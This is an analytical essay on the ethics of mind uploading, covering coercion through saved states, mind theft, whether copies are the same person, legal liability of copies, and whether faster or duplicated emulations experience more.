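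Often the interrogator would not need the original, because the copy knows everything the original knew at the time of the save. Rehearsing on the copy matters most when the interrogator needs something only the original can give, such as a signature, a vote or a password chosen since the save. Rehearsal becomes less reliable as the saved state ages, because the original has had experiences the copy lacks.

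In each of these cases, the original hears an offer, considers it and agrees for her own reasons, and nobody has altered her mind. But her agency is weaker, because her refusals no longer affect what happens and the holder in effect chooses her answer. Ordinarily, a person who says no forces the other side to improve the offer or give up. Here the copies have already said no hundreds of times, which took the holder only computing, and the original hears only the offer she accepts.

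Advertisers and political campaigns already test messages on volunteers who resemble their audience, but rehearsing an argument on an emulation's saved state shows what works on her in particular. An argument found this way may still be a good one, but a search for whatever works will turn up appeals to her loneliness or her fear of seeming rude as readily as good reasons. Rehearsal seems harmless only when the emulation controls it, for instance when she asks copies of herself how they would feel about a new job.

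An emulation that knew of the danger could partly protect itself. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and to suspect that they are in one whenever something unusual happens. A suspicious emulation could consult an adviser before deciding anything. The rehearsals would then leave out the adviser's part in the decision, unless the holder also had a saved state of the adviser. The emulation could also fix its lowest price in advance and ignore all argument, but then it would turn down some offers it ought to accept.

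Lawful access carries some of the same risks. Hanson expects archived copies to help courts establish what people knew and intended. A court could run a copy of a defendant saved on the night of a crime and question it without the copy knowing that it was giving evidence. If an emulation saved itself every five minutes, a court could question a copy from any of those saves.

### Theft and consent

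IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* quotes a writer named Seel, who warns, "The moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control." Seel compares an upload to money in a bank, which is also stored electronically and is usually, but not always, safe. This comparison understates the risk, because copying a mind leaves the original untouched and the victim may never know it happened. A bank customer can see that money is missing, and the bank can refund it, but nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a mind.

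Hanson expects most emulations to fear that mind theft would lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments, though he expects some to let anyone copy and run them. He thinks many ways of preventing theft would be available, and several of his forecasts suggest people would use them. Emulations would want reliable records of who had copied whom, and could usually verify whom they were dealing with, so a stolen copy would struggle to pass as a legitimate one. Hanson also expects mind theft to cause great moral outrage and attract charitable efforts.

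He adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, because an emulation would earn little more than its hardware costs. This is his weakest reason for optimism, since he puts most wages within a factor of four of the hardware cost, and a stolen worker who earned only twice that cost would still double the thief's money. Low wages also don't deter someone who wants a saved state to rehearse on, a victim to torture, or a company's secrets, which a single copy is enough to reveal.

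Backups make theft easier. If an emulation keeps copies at ten sites, and each site has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in any year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is 63%. Encryption helps, but losing the key would make every backup unreadable. Cryptographers can split a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. Encryption protects stored states much better than running ones, because a computer normally has to decrypt an emulation to run it.

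Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) connect this to how openly researchers should develop emulation. They argue that open technology would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) points out that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, and warns of "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". He proposes strict privacy protection and tamper-resistant hardware or encrypted simulation. He would also give emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since that hardware is in a sense their body.

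In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) doubts that this is enough, because the people who enforce the rules could abuse their power too. He compares emulations to small children, who depend on others to survive, but emulations might remain dependent all their lives without having agreed to it. He proposes instead that agencies compete to protect emulations, which would pay for the service and could switch if an agency served them badly. Agencies looking for customers would have a reason to search for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use.

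Competition between agencies would help emulations that have money and are free to move. It would do much less for a stolen copy, whose captor controls its earnings and its contact with the outside world. Switching agencies also doesn't undo copying, since an agency that has lost a customer may still have her saved state. Monitoring energy use might catch the first thieves, because at today's efficiency even an emulation with the simplest neurons would draw megawatts. But a saved state in storage uses no power, and better hardware would make active copies easier to hide.

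Unlike a living person, an emulation can be restored to a saved state and asked for consent again until it agrees. If a saved state would agree to a dangerous job in 5% of runs, an operator has a 90% chance of getting a yes within 45 attempts. The copy that agreed would sincerely say that it had agreed the first time anyone asked. Consent from a restored state therefore means little unless someone outside the operator's control records the refusals and treats them as binding. A running emulation that remembers earlier requests is better protected, because it can complain about them.

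### Would backups make people reckless?

Backups make a fatal accident less serious. An emulation that fell while climbing a cliff in a robot body might lose the body and the hour since its last save. Evidence from living people suggests this would encourage some risk-taking. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because protected drivers drove more dangerously. Later studies have mostly found that riskier driving offsets only part of the added safety.

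How much bolder backups made emulations would depend on whether they saw a restored copy as themselves. A climber who thought of a fatal fall as death, even with a backup, would be as careful as we are. Bold emulations would also need to keep their backups away from danger. If three copies all took up risky lives, and each one's yearly chance of destruction rose from 1% to 10%, the chance of losing all three in a year would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. That chance would rise far less if one copy climbed and the other two were backups stored at home.

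Carelessness with other people seems a greater danger than carelessness with oneself. An emulation knows how old its own backup is and how it feels about being restored from it, but it may assume that a stranger has a recent one. Emulations with little money might rarely make backups, and biological people could not make them at all. An emulation driving too fast with its computer on board might lose only an hour of memories in a crash that permanently killed a pedestrian with no backup.

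The ability to store minds could encourage a less noticeable kind of neglect. According to io9, Sandberg asked in a talk when we should terminate an emulation with a bad life, and whether we would store it indefinitely instead. Storage is so cheap that an owner who would hesitate to delete an unwanted emulation might pause it and never restart it. Someone could still reverse that decision, but if no one did, the emulation would lose as much of its future as if the owner had deleted it.

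Shulman extends the argument to war. He imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. For people concerned with their own survival, a 90% chance of death is a disaster. A group of copies whose members accept deletion every day would see the same loss as routine, and could replace its members as soon as it had built new hardware from the spoils. But a strike that destroyed the enemy might leave few spoils, and the attacker would also have lost most of the computers it needs to run its backups. Hanson expects emulations to fear war's destruction even if they need not fear death. That would restrain them less than fear of death restrains people now, because a power that expected to rebuild quickly could still decide that the war was worth the losses.

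## Whether a copy is the same person

The copies in Shulman's imagined war treat deletion as routine. Whether they are right depends on what makes a later person the same as an earlier one, and philosophers disagree about that even for people with biological brains.

Suppose Ana has lived as an emulation since a laboratory scanned her brain and destroyed it in the process. On Monday night the operator saves her state and stops her. On Tuesday the operator starts two copies from that state on separate machines. One copy works all day on a company's accounts while the other rests. The operator plans to end the working copy on Wednesday, though she remembers everything Ana remembered on Monday, as well as Tuesday's work.

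The *Personal Identity* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the issue is numerical identity, meaning whether an earlier and a later being are one thing or two. Two new chairs can be exactly alike and still be two chairs. Identity is transitive, so if Ana were both the working copy and the resting copy, the two copies would be one person. They can't be, because by Tuesday evening one is tired and the other isn't.

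### A death or a forgotten day

On a biological view, a person is a living human organism and lasts only as long as the organism or its brain does. The philosopher Eric Olson defends this view by pointing out that a human animal is sitting in your chair, and it thinks because it has a working brain. If you were something other than that animal, two beings would be thinking your thoughts, and it is simpler to suppose that you are the animal. On this view, Ana died when the laboratory cut up her brain, and neither copy is Ana. But if the working copy is conscious, ending her on Wednesday may still kill somebody, though not Ana, whose childhood she remembers.

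Psychological views start from cases like John Locke's story of a prince whose soul, with all its memories, enters a cobbler's body. Locke thought it obvious that the prince now lives in the cobbler's body. On these views a person survives as whoever continues her memories, intentions and character, so Ana would have survived if the operator had started only one copy. She cannot be both of two copies, because identity is transitive and the copies would then be the same person as each other. Some philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if her mind does not branch. On this view, Ana stopped existing on Tuesday, and ending the working copy kills a new person who is one day old.

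The no-branching condition oddly implies that the resting copy would have been Ana if the working copy's machine had failed to start, even though nothing about the resting copy would have been different. Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory accepts this kind of dependence on other copies. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) explains that, on this theory, a person survives as whoever continues her most closely, provided the continuation is close enough and nobody ties. If the operator had started the resting copy from a month-old save, the working copy would probably have been the closest continuer, and Ana herself would die on Wednesday. It is hard to believe that her death could depend on the age of someone else's saved state.

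David Lewis avoided the problem in 1976 by treating a person as a whole life and allowing two lives to share their early years, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, two people were already present on Monday, thinking the same thoughts, and neither of them began or ended on Tuesday. Ending the working copy would kill one of them, a woman who is as old as her memories suggest. The difficulty with this view is that the number of people present on Monday depends on whether an operator makes a copy on Tuesday.

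Derek Parfit objected to Lewis with a case much like Ana's on Wednesday. On Monday Ana hopes to survive, but if one of the two people dies soon after the split, that person does not get what she hoped for. Lewis replied that the two shared the hope, so it could only have been a hope that at least one of them would survive. This reply addresses the hope Ana had on Monday, but not the hopes of her own that the working copy will have by Wednesday.

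Parfit thought that identity is not what matters. If Ana would have been content with one successor, having two can't be as bad as having none, because each is related to her exactly as a single successor would have been. She can't be identical to both copies, but she can be psychologically connected to both, so he concluded that this connection is what she has reason to care about. He imagined a scanner that sends a replica of him to Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a failing heart, and thought dying in that situation would be about as good as ordinary survival. He compared it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for a while and erases the memory of that time.

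| View | Where Ana is on Tuesday | What happens on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | nowhere, since she died in the scan | perhaps the death of someone else |
| Psychological, without branching | nowhere, since she ended at the split | the death of a person one day old |
| Lewis | two people who shared her past | the death of one of them |
| Parfit | both copies continue her equally | something close to forgetting a day |

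Supporters of emulation disagree about this too. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) report in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that some regard every branch as a distinct person from the start, so ending one is a death. Others, including Hayworth, think identity consists mainly of memories, which could make deleting a branch permissible as long as the memories persist.

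The comparison with forgetting works best for very short separations. If the copies had run apart for one second, someone would still have died on Lewis's view and the no-branching view, though it is hard to say what anyone would have lost. After ten years, the loss would be enormous on any of the psychological views. The cases also differ because someone who forgets a day wakes up the next morning, while the working copy does not. Parfit would answer that the resting copy's morning is about as good for the working copy as one of her own. That is true only if all that matters to us about a future is how closely it connects with our present minds, which is the main point on which he and his opponents disagree.

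### Whether uploading preserves anyone

Many philosophers would say that Ana died in the original scan. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives an argument on each side. He thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious, but points out that being conscious does not make it the same person. An exact twin would have experiences just like yours, but if you were killed, you would not survive as your twin.

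The argument against survival begins with a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. Destroying the brain during the scan would not change DigiDave, so it is hard to see why it would make him Dave.

One argument that a person survives uploading starts from a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way, until after 100 months none of the original brain is left. No single replacement seems enough to kill him. If losing one neuron could kill him, the everyday death of neurons might be killing all of us. The surgeons could also replace the whole brain over hours, minutes or seconds, or all at once. If Dave survives the slow version, and speed makes no difference in principle, he also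 survives an instant upload.

These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the argument against survival is that Dave survives as both beings, as Parfit would say. He thinks the best reply to the argument for survival is that the intermediate stages, part brain and part machine, are vital to a person's survival. A ship remains the same ship while sailors replace its planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism about survival, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload and considers a gradual one safest. Ana's scan had no intermediate stages, and neither does restoring an emulation from a backup, so anyone who thinks the scan killed her has some reason to think a restored emulation is a new person too.

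Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, objects more generally that uploading can preserve only things that consist of information. He compares it to a fax machine, which sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper rather than the sheet itself. A novel survives if someone scans the manuscript and then burns it, because any number of copies can contain the same novel, but no photograph of a painting, however good, preserves the painting. The standard theories of identity treat a person as a particular thing, like a painting, and if they are right, uploading can't preserve anyone. But if a person is more like a novel, both of Ana's copies contain her.

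Goldwater does not decide whether a person could be like a novel. The comparison seems weak, because a novel doesn't change or get tired, while the two copies have different memories by Tuesday evening. But his argument is a serious problem for people who call themselves a pattern of information and expect to remain one particular person. Their best reply is probably that a particular thing can sometimes move from one material to another, as a sound does when it passes from air into water. Goldwater rejects a similar idea about letters, because a faxed letter would have to turn from paper into radio waves and back. Whether a mind is more like a letter or a sound is unresolved.

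### What people believe

In 2009 the website PhilPapers surveyed 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death, while among those who favoured a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% death.

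McKenzie and colleagues report that in the 2020 survey, 40.1% chose death and 35.2% chose survival. The 1,785 respondents came from a different population, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* page, so these figures don't show that philosophers changed their minds. The survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Just over half of those who answered called it death, and a little over a quarter called it survival.

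People who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival are more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 of them in 2025 whether a full emulation would be a genuine revival. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The organisers recruited this tiny sample through a conference and its speakers' contacts, in a field that attracts optimists. One respondent noted that a faithful emulation would keep its original's opinion on the question. An emulation's belief that it has survived is therefore very weak evidence that it has.

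Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested whether people ordinarily judge that one person can be in two places at once, using six experiments with 656 people recruited online. In one story, Derek enters a teletransporter on Earth. A man steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, while another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of the 50 people who read it, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets. In another story, surgeons put the two halves of his brain into two new bodies, and the figures were 73% and 51%. In a later story, people placed Derek on both planets about as often when the two men stayed there for a week as when they stayed for a second.

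In the story about the week, both men step back into the teletransporter, whereas Ana's copies never come together again, so we can't conclude that most people would see Wednesday as a forgotten day. *One—But Not the Same* also points out that people use "the same person" in more than one sense. An old man may not be "the same person" he was as a boy, though both are stages in one man's life. Woike and colleagues asked people to imagine that an accident had split them in two. When asked whether they were now two people, some agreed strongly, but more disagreed strongly.

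Emulations might come to accept deletion far more widely than people do now, whether or not they had good reasons. Operators can use emulations who accept deletion for short-lived copies, so they would have reason to copy them more often. Suppose one emulation in a hundred accepts deletion at first. If the number who accept it doubled ten times while the number who refuse stayed the same, 91% would accept it, without anyone having heard a new argument. Selection would spread the belief that deletion is acceptable just as well if it were false, so the belief's popularity would not be evidence that it was true.

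### What Ana should expect on Monday

On Monday evening Ana already knows that one copy will rest, that the other will work, and that both will remember being her. She may tell herself that she has a 50% chance of a day off, though a 50% chance ordinarily means that she doesn't yet know something, such as how a coin will land.

On the no-branching view, she should expect neither day, because she won't exist on Tuesday. On Parfit's view, she can look forward to the rest and dread the work, certain of each, although nobody will experience both. Lewis's view seems to allow a 50% chance of working, since two people are present on Monday and one of them will work. But they share every thought, so whenever one wonders what will happen to her, the other wonders the same thing.

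The figure could still describe how much weight Ana gives to each successor. Suppose she rates a day's rest at 10 and a day's work at 2. If she gives each successor half weight, the split is worth 6, and she would prefer a single successor who rests, worth 10. If she counts both days in full, the split is worth 12, and she would choose it. Which sum she should use depends on whether she sees an extra successor as an extra good or as a division of her own future, not on the number of copies.

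Treating a split as a gamble is most misleading when the stakes are high. Many people would accept a 1% risk of an agonising day for a large reward. If Ana instead made 100 copies and one of them had the agonising day, somebody would be certain to suffer, and would remember having agreed to it. A safer test is whether Ana would be willing to do the work if no rest followed, because the working copy will get none.

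### Not knowing which copy one is

On Tuesday morning the 50% has a clearer meaning. If both copies wake in identical rooms, each knows that one of them will work but not whether she is the one. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, considers a more dramatic case. Dr. Evil, on his moon base, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message, which he knows to be true, that his enemies have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has the same experiences as he does, and they will torture it unless it acts as Dr. Evil would if he were surrendering. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think himself equally likely to be either of them, and should surrender. His memories of being Dr. Evil don't help him tell which one he is, since the duplicate has them too.

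To show that the two possibilities deserve exactly equal confidence, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga claims that, on waking, Al should consider heads:

- 10% likely;
- still 10% likely if he learns that he is Al;
- still 10% likely if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

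Only one set of probabilities meets all three conditions. Al has to give 5% to being Al after heads, 5% to being the duplicate after heads, and 45% to being each of them after tails. He should therefore think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate.

The last condition is the controversial one. Elga defends it by changing the story so that only one of the two wakes, Al if a coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. He argues that whoever wakes learns nothing new about the coin. If the person who woke trusted his memory of being Al, he would always conclude that it landed heads, even though it usually lands tails.

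Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this reasoning is circular. If Al started out 80% confident that he was Al, waking up would be evidence for heads, and the probability of heads would rise from 10% to about 31%. It stays at 10% only if he starts out 50% confident, which is what Elga wanted to prove.

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, attacks both the principle and the argument for it. He thinks Elga confuses risk, where we know the chances, with uncertainty, where we don't. He also imagines a woman with infinitely many duplicates, each with its own number. If she is equally confident of having each number, her confidence in each must be zero. But she is certain to have one of the numbers, so her confidence levels should add up to one, and zeros don't. No operator could run infinitely many copies, so this is a stronger objection to the principle as a general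 law than as a guide for Ana.

The operator can avoid the dispute by tossing a fair coin on Tuesday to decide which machine gets the work. A copy then has a 50% chance of being the one who works, whatever odds she gives to being on one machine rather than the other.

A thief could exploit a person's doubt about which copy she is. Suppose a thief runs nine stolen copies of Ana in rooms exactly like hers and sends all ten the same message, threatening that any stolen copy that refuses to transfer her savings will suffer. Only the tenth Ana can actually move the money. If she believed the message and followed Elga's principle, she would be 90% sure that she was one of the stolen copies, and she would probably pay. Elga is uneasy about such cases. Dr. Evil could protect himself by making hundreds of duplicates in advance, each of which would suffer if it surrendered. His enemies could respond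 with thousands and he with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race". Such a race would be practical if minds were easy to copy. Ana's best defence is to doubt the message, since a thief could send it without running any copies.

### The house, the debt, the promises and the crime

Suppose that on Monday Ana owns a house worth $400,000 and owes a bank $100,000. She has promised to drive one friend to hospital on Friday and to keep another friend's secret. A year earlier she stole from her employer, a crime that carries a ten-year sentence. If her mind were then copied, a court would have to decide what happens to her property, debt, promises and criminal liability before philosophers had agreed on whether the copy is Ana.

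The experiments by Woike and colleagues give some idea of what people would think fair. The imagined accident divided a person's body, personality, memory, friends and possessions between two successors. When 704 participants shared out $100,000 of insurance money, the most common choice was an equal split, though successors with the memory or the personality got more on average. Another 821 participants had to choose one successor to receive an inheritance. Having the original's memory multiplied the odds of being chosen by 9.5, and having the personality multiplied them by 3.7, while having the possessions made no clear difference. Ana's copies both have her memory and personality, so these results support treating them equally. However, participants were allocating money that nobody had yet received, not debts or guilt.

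| | Equal division | One successor of record | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | half each | all to the named copy | both own it together |
| Debt | $50,000 each | $100,000 from the named copy | the bank can collect all of it from either |
| Drive to hospital | nobody can do half of it | the named copy drives | both must ensure that one drives |
| Ten-year sentence | five years each | ten years for the named copy | ten years each |

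Equal division works well for property if Ana agreed to the copying. Otherwise a thief could start a copy of her and claim half the house through that copy. Equal division works badly for debts and prison sentences. If Ana made ten copies and ended nine, the bank could collect only $10,000 of a $100,000 debt unless the survivor took over the other shares. Ten copies of a criminal would each serve only one year of a ten-year sentence.

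If there is one successor of record, a bank knows exactly whom to pursue. This also fits the natural view Chalmers describes, that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and DigiDave does not. But Ana could leave the house to the resting copy and the debt to the working copy, and the debt would disappear on Wednesday. To prevent this, the law would have to make debts follow property. Even then, the other copy would wake up owning nothing, despite remembering having paid for a house.

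Joint liability protects other people best, because no amount of copying reduces what they can claim. If the resting copy paid the whole debt, she could demand half from the working copy, or from whatever the working copy left behind. Whether both copies have to act on a promise depends on what Ana promised. If one copy drives the friend to hospital, the other no longer has to, but both have to keep the secret, since either could reveal it.

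The no-branching view would let any criminal escape punishment by copying herself, because if Ana ended at the split, neither copy stole anything. But both copies remember choosing to steal and still have the character that led to the choice, so there is good reason to hold both responsible. Together they would serve twenty years for one theft, but neither would serve more than Ana would have.

Copies should share responsibility only for what they did before the split. If the working copy steals on impulse on Tuesday, the resting copy had no part in it. But suppose Ana planned the theft on Monday, intending the working copy to steal the money and be gone by Wednesday while the resting copy kept the money. The resting copy should then share the blame, because she made the plan as much as the working copy did. A court would need to know when Ana made the plan, and the state saved on Monday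 night might be the best evidence.

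## What speed and duplication do to experience

A court could divide a debt between Ana's copies without knowing whether either of them feels anything. But running faster or in more copies can make an emulation's life better or worse for it only if the emulation is conscious. The rest of this section assumes that emulations are conscious, though many people doubt it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that consciousness might depend on what a brain is made of as well as on how it works. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious.

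### An hour of pain in 3.6 seconds

Suppose an emulation running at 1,000x has a burn that will hurt for an hour of its own time, which is 3.6 seconds by the clock outside. A person in the next room has an equally painful burn that will hurt for a minute. A doctor who can treat only one of them needs to know which pain is longer.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose that wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They don't argue for this principle. On their view the doctor should treat the emulation. They also ask how long an emulation sentenced to four years in prison should serve. At 1,000x, four years by the clock would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in 35 hours. The principle seems right for a sentence meant as punishment, but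 if the purpose is to protect neighbours who live at human speed, a sentence of four subjective years would protect them for only 35 hours.

Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that we have no good reason to accept the principle. He begins with someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five, and who is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must lie in how time feels rather than in beliefs about time, and he examines two theories of that feeling.

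According to one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts run fast compared with the events we perceive. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen cannot see why a pain of the same intensity should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are running faster than events.

An emulation running at 1,000x is a good test of this theory, because every process in it speeds up equally. If its virtual surroundings speed up too, it cannot notice its own speed, and a virtual hour feels like an ordinary hour. If it could then see the physical world, outside events would seem extremely slow, but it would be strange if the view made a burn a thousand times worse. Mogensen seems right that this kind of comparison can't measure pain.

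The other theory says that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it fills more of them. There is some evidence for frames, since people looking at a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. The accelerated emulation would get as many frames in 3.6 seconds as a person gets in an hour, which appears to support Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But Mogensen thinks that a mind's experience could also flow continuously, and that counting frames gives absurd results for such a mind. If an unbroken stretch of experience counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second.

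He can think of two ways in which frames might still matter:

- Shorter frames might catch peaks of pain that longer ones blur. If the badness of pain rises with the square of its intensity, a pain that alternates between 8 and 2 averages 34, while a steady 5 scores only 25. This makes no difference to a pain that never varies. It would not apply to the accelerated emulation either, because its pain signals have sped up along with its frames.
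- Frames might be short bursts of experience with unconscious gaps between them. If a burst lasts x and a gap lasts y, packing the bursts closer together can make a pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y ÷ x. With gaps as long as the bursts, the limit is two. To reach 1,000, pain would have to fill only a thousandth of the time that we think it does.

A uniform speed-up would not approach that limit, because it shortens the bursts as much as the gaps. Pain fills the same share of a much shorter period. On this model, the emulation's burn amounts to only 3.6 seconds' worth of pain, so the doctor should treat the person.

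### The same life at two speeds

Many people answer Mogensen with a thought experiment that he sets out himself. Probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Computers then simulate her life several times, once over decades and once in less than an hour. Every run contains the same experiences in the same order, and no Simone could tell which run she was in. It seems to follow that all the runs contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

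Mogensen replies that two experiences can be impossible to tell apart and still differ in how bad they are. Suppose two minds with almost no memory feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain matches moment 2t of the longer one. Neither mind could notice a difference between any two matching moments, but the longer pain is surely worse.

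The example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't settle Simone's case. A pain that lasts twice as long normally involves twice as much brain activity, so people who count subjective time would also call it worse, whereas Simone's runs all contain the same activity. If the two-second mind were simply the one-second mind at half speed, whether its pain was worse would be the question in dispute.

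Another argument for treating the runs as equal is that they carry out the same computation, and the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, specifies the order of steps but not how long they take. Mogensen replies that experience happens in time, which the model leaves out. This is a fair reply to an argument from Turing machines, but a critic could make the case without computers by comparing two brains in which the same physical events happen in the same order, twice as fast in one as in the other.

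A better argument appears in the comments on Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper. One reader points out that lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it. Saving an emulation in the middle of a pain and restarting it a year later does not give it a year of pain, so pausing it for a millisecond after every step should not add pain either. People who measure pain by clock time could leave out the pauses, but then the badness of a pain would depend on whether the operator slowed the machine by adding pauses or by using fewer processors so that each step took longer. The emulation could not tell the difference, and it is hard to see why it should matter.

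This is a good reason to count the hour as an hour. It depends on how much happens in the mind rather than on how time feels, so it avoids much of Mogensen's criticism. But it works only for comparing one mind with itself at different speeds. As Mogensen notes, nobody has a unit for comparing the amount of thought in two very different minds.

Mogensen still gives a probability of 10% to 30% that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, though he says the figures are not very stable. If the doctor gave the same probabilities to subjective time for emulations, the expected length of the burn would be between 6 and 18 minutes. That is well above the other patient's one minute, so a doctor who reasoned this way would treat the emulation even while thinking Mogensen was probably right.

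### Growing old in a few months

A fast emulation would quickly lose touch with slower friends. At 1,000x, a friend's eight-hour sleep lasts 11 months for the emulation, and the week between calls lasts 19 years. If both friends were 30 at one call, the fast one would be 49 at the next. Grace writes that some emulations would live whole lifetimes while others were starting a single thought. The fast friend could pause herself until the other answered, so that she noticed no wait, but her colleagues would carry on without her.

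She would also age. Her software need not copy the decay of living cells, but Hanson thinks her mind would still lose flexibility with experience. Large computer programs often do too, because each change has to fit around all the earlier ones, until starting again is easier than making another change. He puts the limit for emulations at a few subjective centuries. If that meant three, a worker running at 1,000x who started in January could be obsolete by May. Hanson expects older emulations to be calmer, more trusting, more attached to one another and less inclined to crime than young ones. Emulations would know roughly how they were going to age, because they could watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs.

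Evidence from living people supports a milder claim. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine analysed tests taken by tens of thousands of people and reported in 2015 that the speed of mental processing peaks at around 18 and vocabulary after 60. Part of the slowing must come from ageing tissue, which an emulation could avoid. But Michael Ramscar and colleagues used computer models of learning to argue in 2014 that older people are slower partly because they have more knowledge to search through. That would affect an emulation too. Nobody is known to have lived past 122, so "a few centuries" is a guess.

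The evidence on isolation is mixed. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through that period in half a day. One of the men had symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no signs of distress. Prisoners in solitary confinement harm themselves more often than other prisoners, though prisons also tend to isolate people who are already unwell. An emulation with plenty of equally fast friends might do better than the six men, who had only one another. Hanson imagines a lone programmer spending a subjective lifetime on one piece of software, which would be much closer to solitary confinement.

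Hanson thinks that emulations who could no longer compete would retire to a slow speed, which costs very little per clock hour. He compares them to ghosts, since other emulations would not see them in virtual places unless they asked to see them. But each hour a retiree experiences costs at least as much as it did at full speed, so slow retirement spreads a life over more calendar time without giving the retiree more time to experience. Hanson accepts that social instability would limit how long retirees last. He also suggests that the emulation era might take only a year or two, which a retiree at a thousandth of human speed would experience as 9 to 18 hours.

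Slow retirement is also a problem for the view that only clock time counts. On that view, slowing a contented retiree down a thousandfold would produce a thousand times as much pleasure from the same amount of computing. An operator could then do enormous good by making happy minds think more slowly, which is hard to believe.

### Two identical runs

A second identical run adds nothing to what a mind can work out, but it might add experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than sharing one. He leaves aside whether they are one person or two.

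Bostrom's main argument is ethical. If identical brains shared one experience, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would do no extra harm if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. He thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If identical brains shared one experience in such a universe, nobody could ever cause any pain.

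Counting identical experiences as one would also undermine science. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1. We can trust our measurement because far more observers get it right than wrong. If identical experiences counted as one, there would be just as many experiences of measuring 3.1 as of measuring 2.7, and our measurement would be no evidence of the true temperature.

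Bostrom could find only one defender of the opposing view, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. If you start as one of them, you never seem to move, yet you finish on the other side of the table, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which brain is which, and that there could be two experiences throughout, however we answer it.

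Kent gives a stronger reason for counting identical runs as one experience. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, the number of times the processing happens might not matter. He adds that it is hard even to say what one run is, since we could imagine splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and calling the result two computers.

Bostrom's paper answers the puzzle about wires by counting two runs as separate if they could diverge, even if they never do. The puzzle concerns a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious mind. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing. Sliding a thin insulator along every line turns the machine into two circuits, and moving the halves apart afterwards only adds distance. The second experience must therefore begin when the insulator goes in. Before that, current could flow around a blockage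 in the upper half of a wire by using the lower half. Afterwards, each half works independently and could respond to different inputs.

The engineer could also split the computer gradually. If she insulates one component after another, the separated parts are at first too simple to have any experience, but as they grow, fragments of the experience exist twice, until all of it does. She could instead put a leaky insulator everywhere at once, so that each pair of half-components has some chance of acting separately and some chance of acting as one. Every part of the mind would then be equally divided, and it would be arbitrary for one experience to become two at some particular level of leakiness. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience can be a fraction, such as 1.78. The pain would feel the same, but there would be more of it than one sufferer would have and less than two would.

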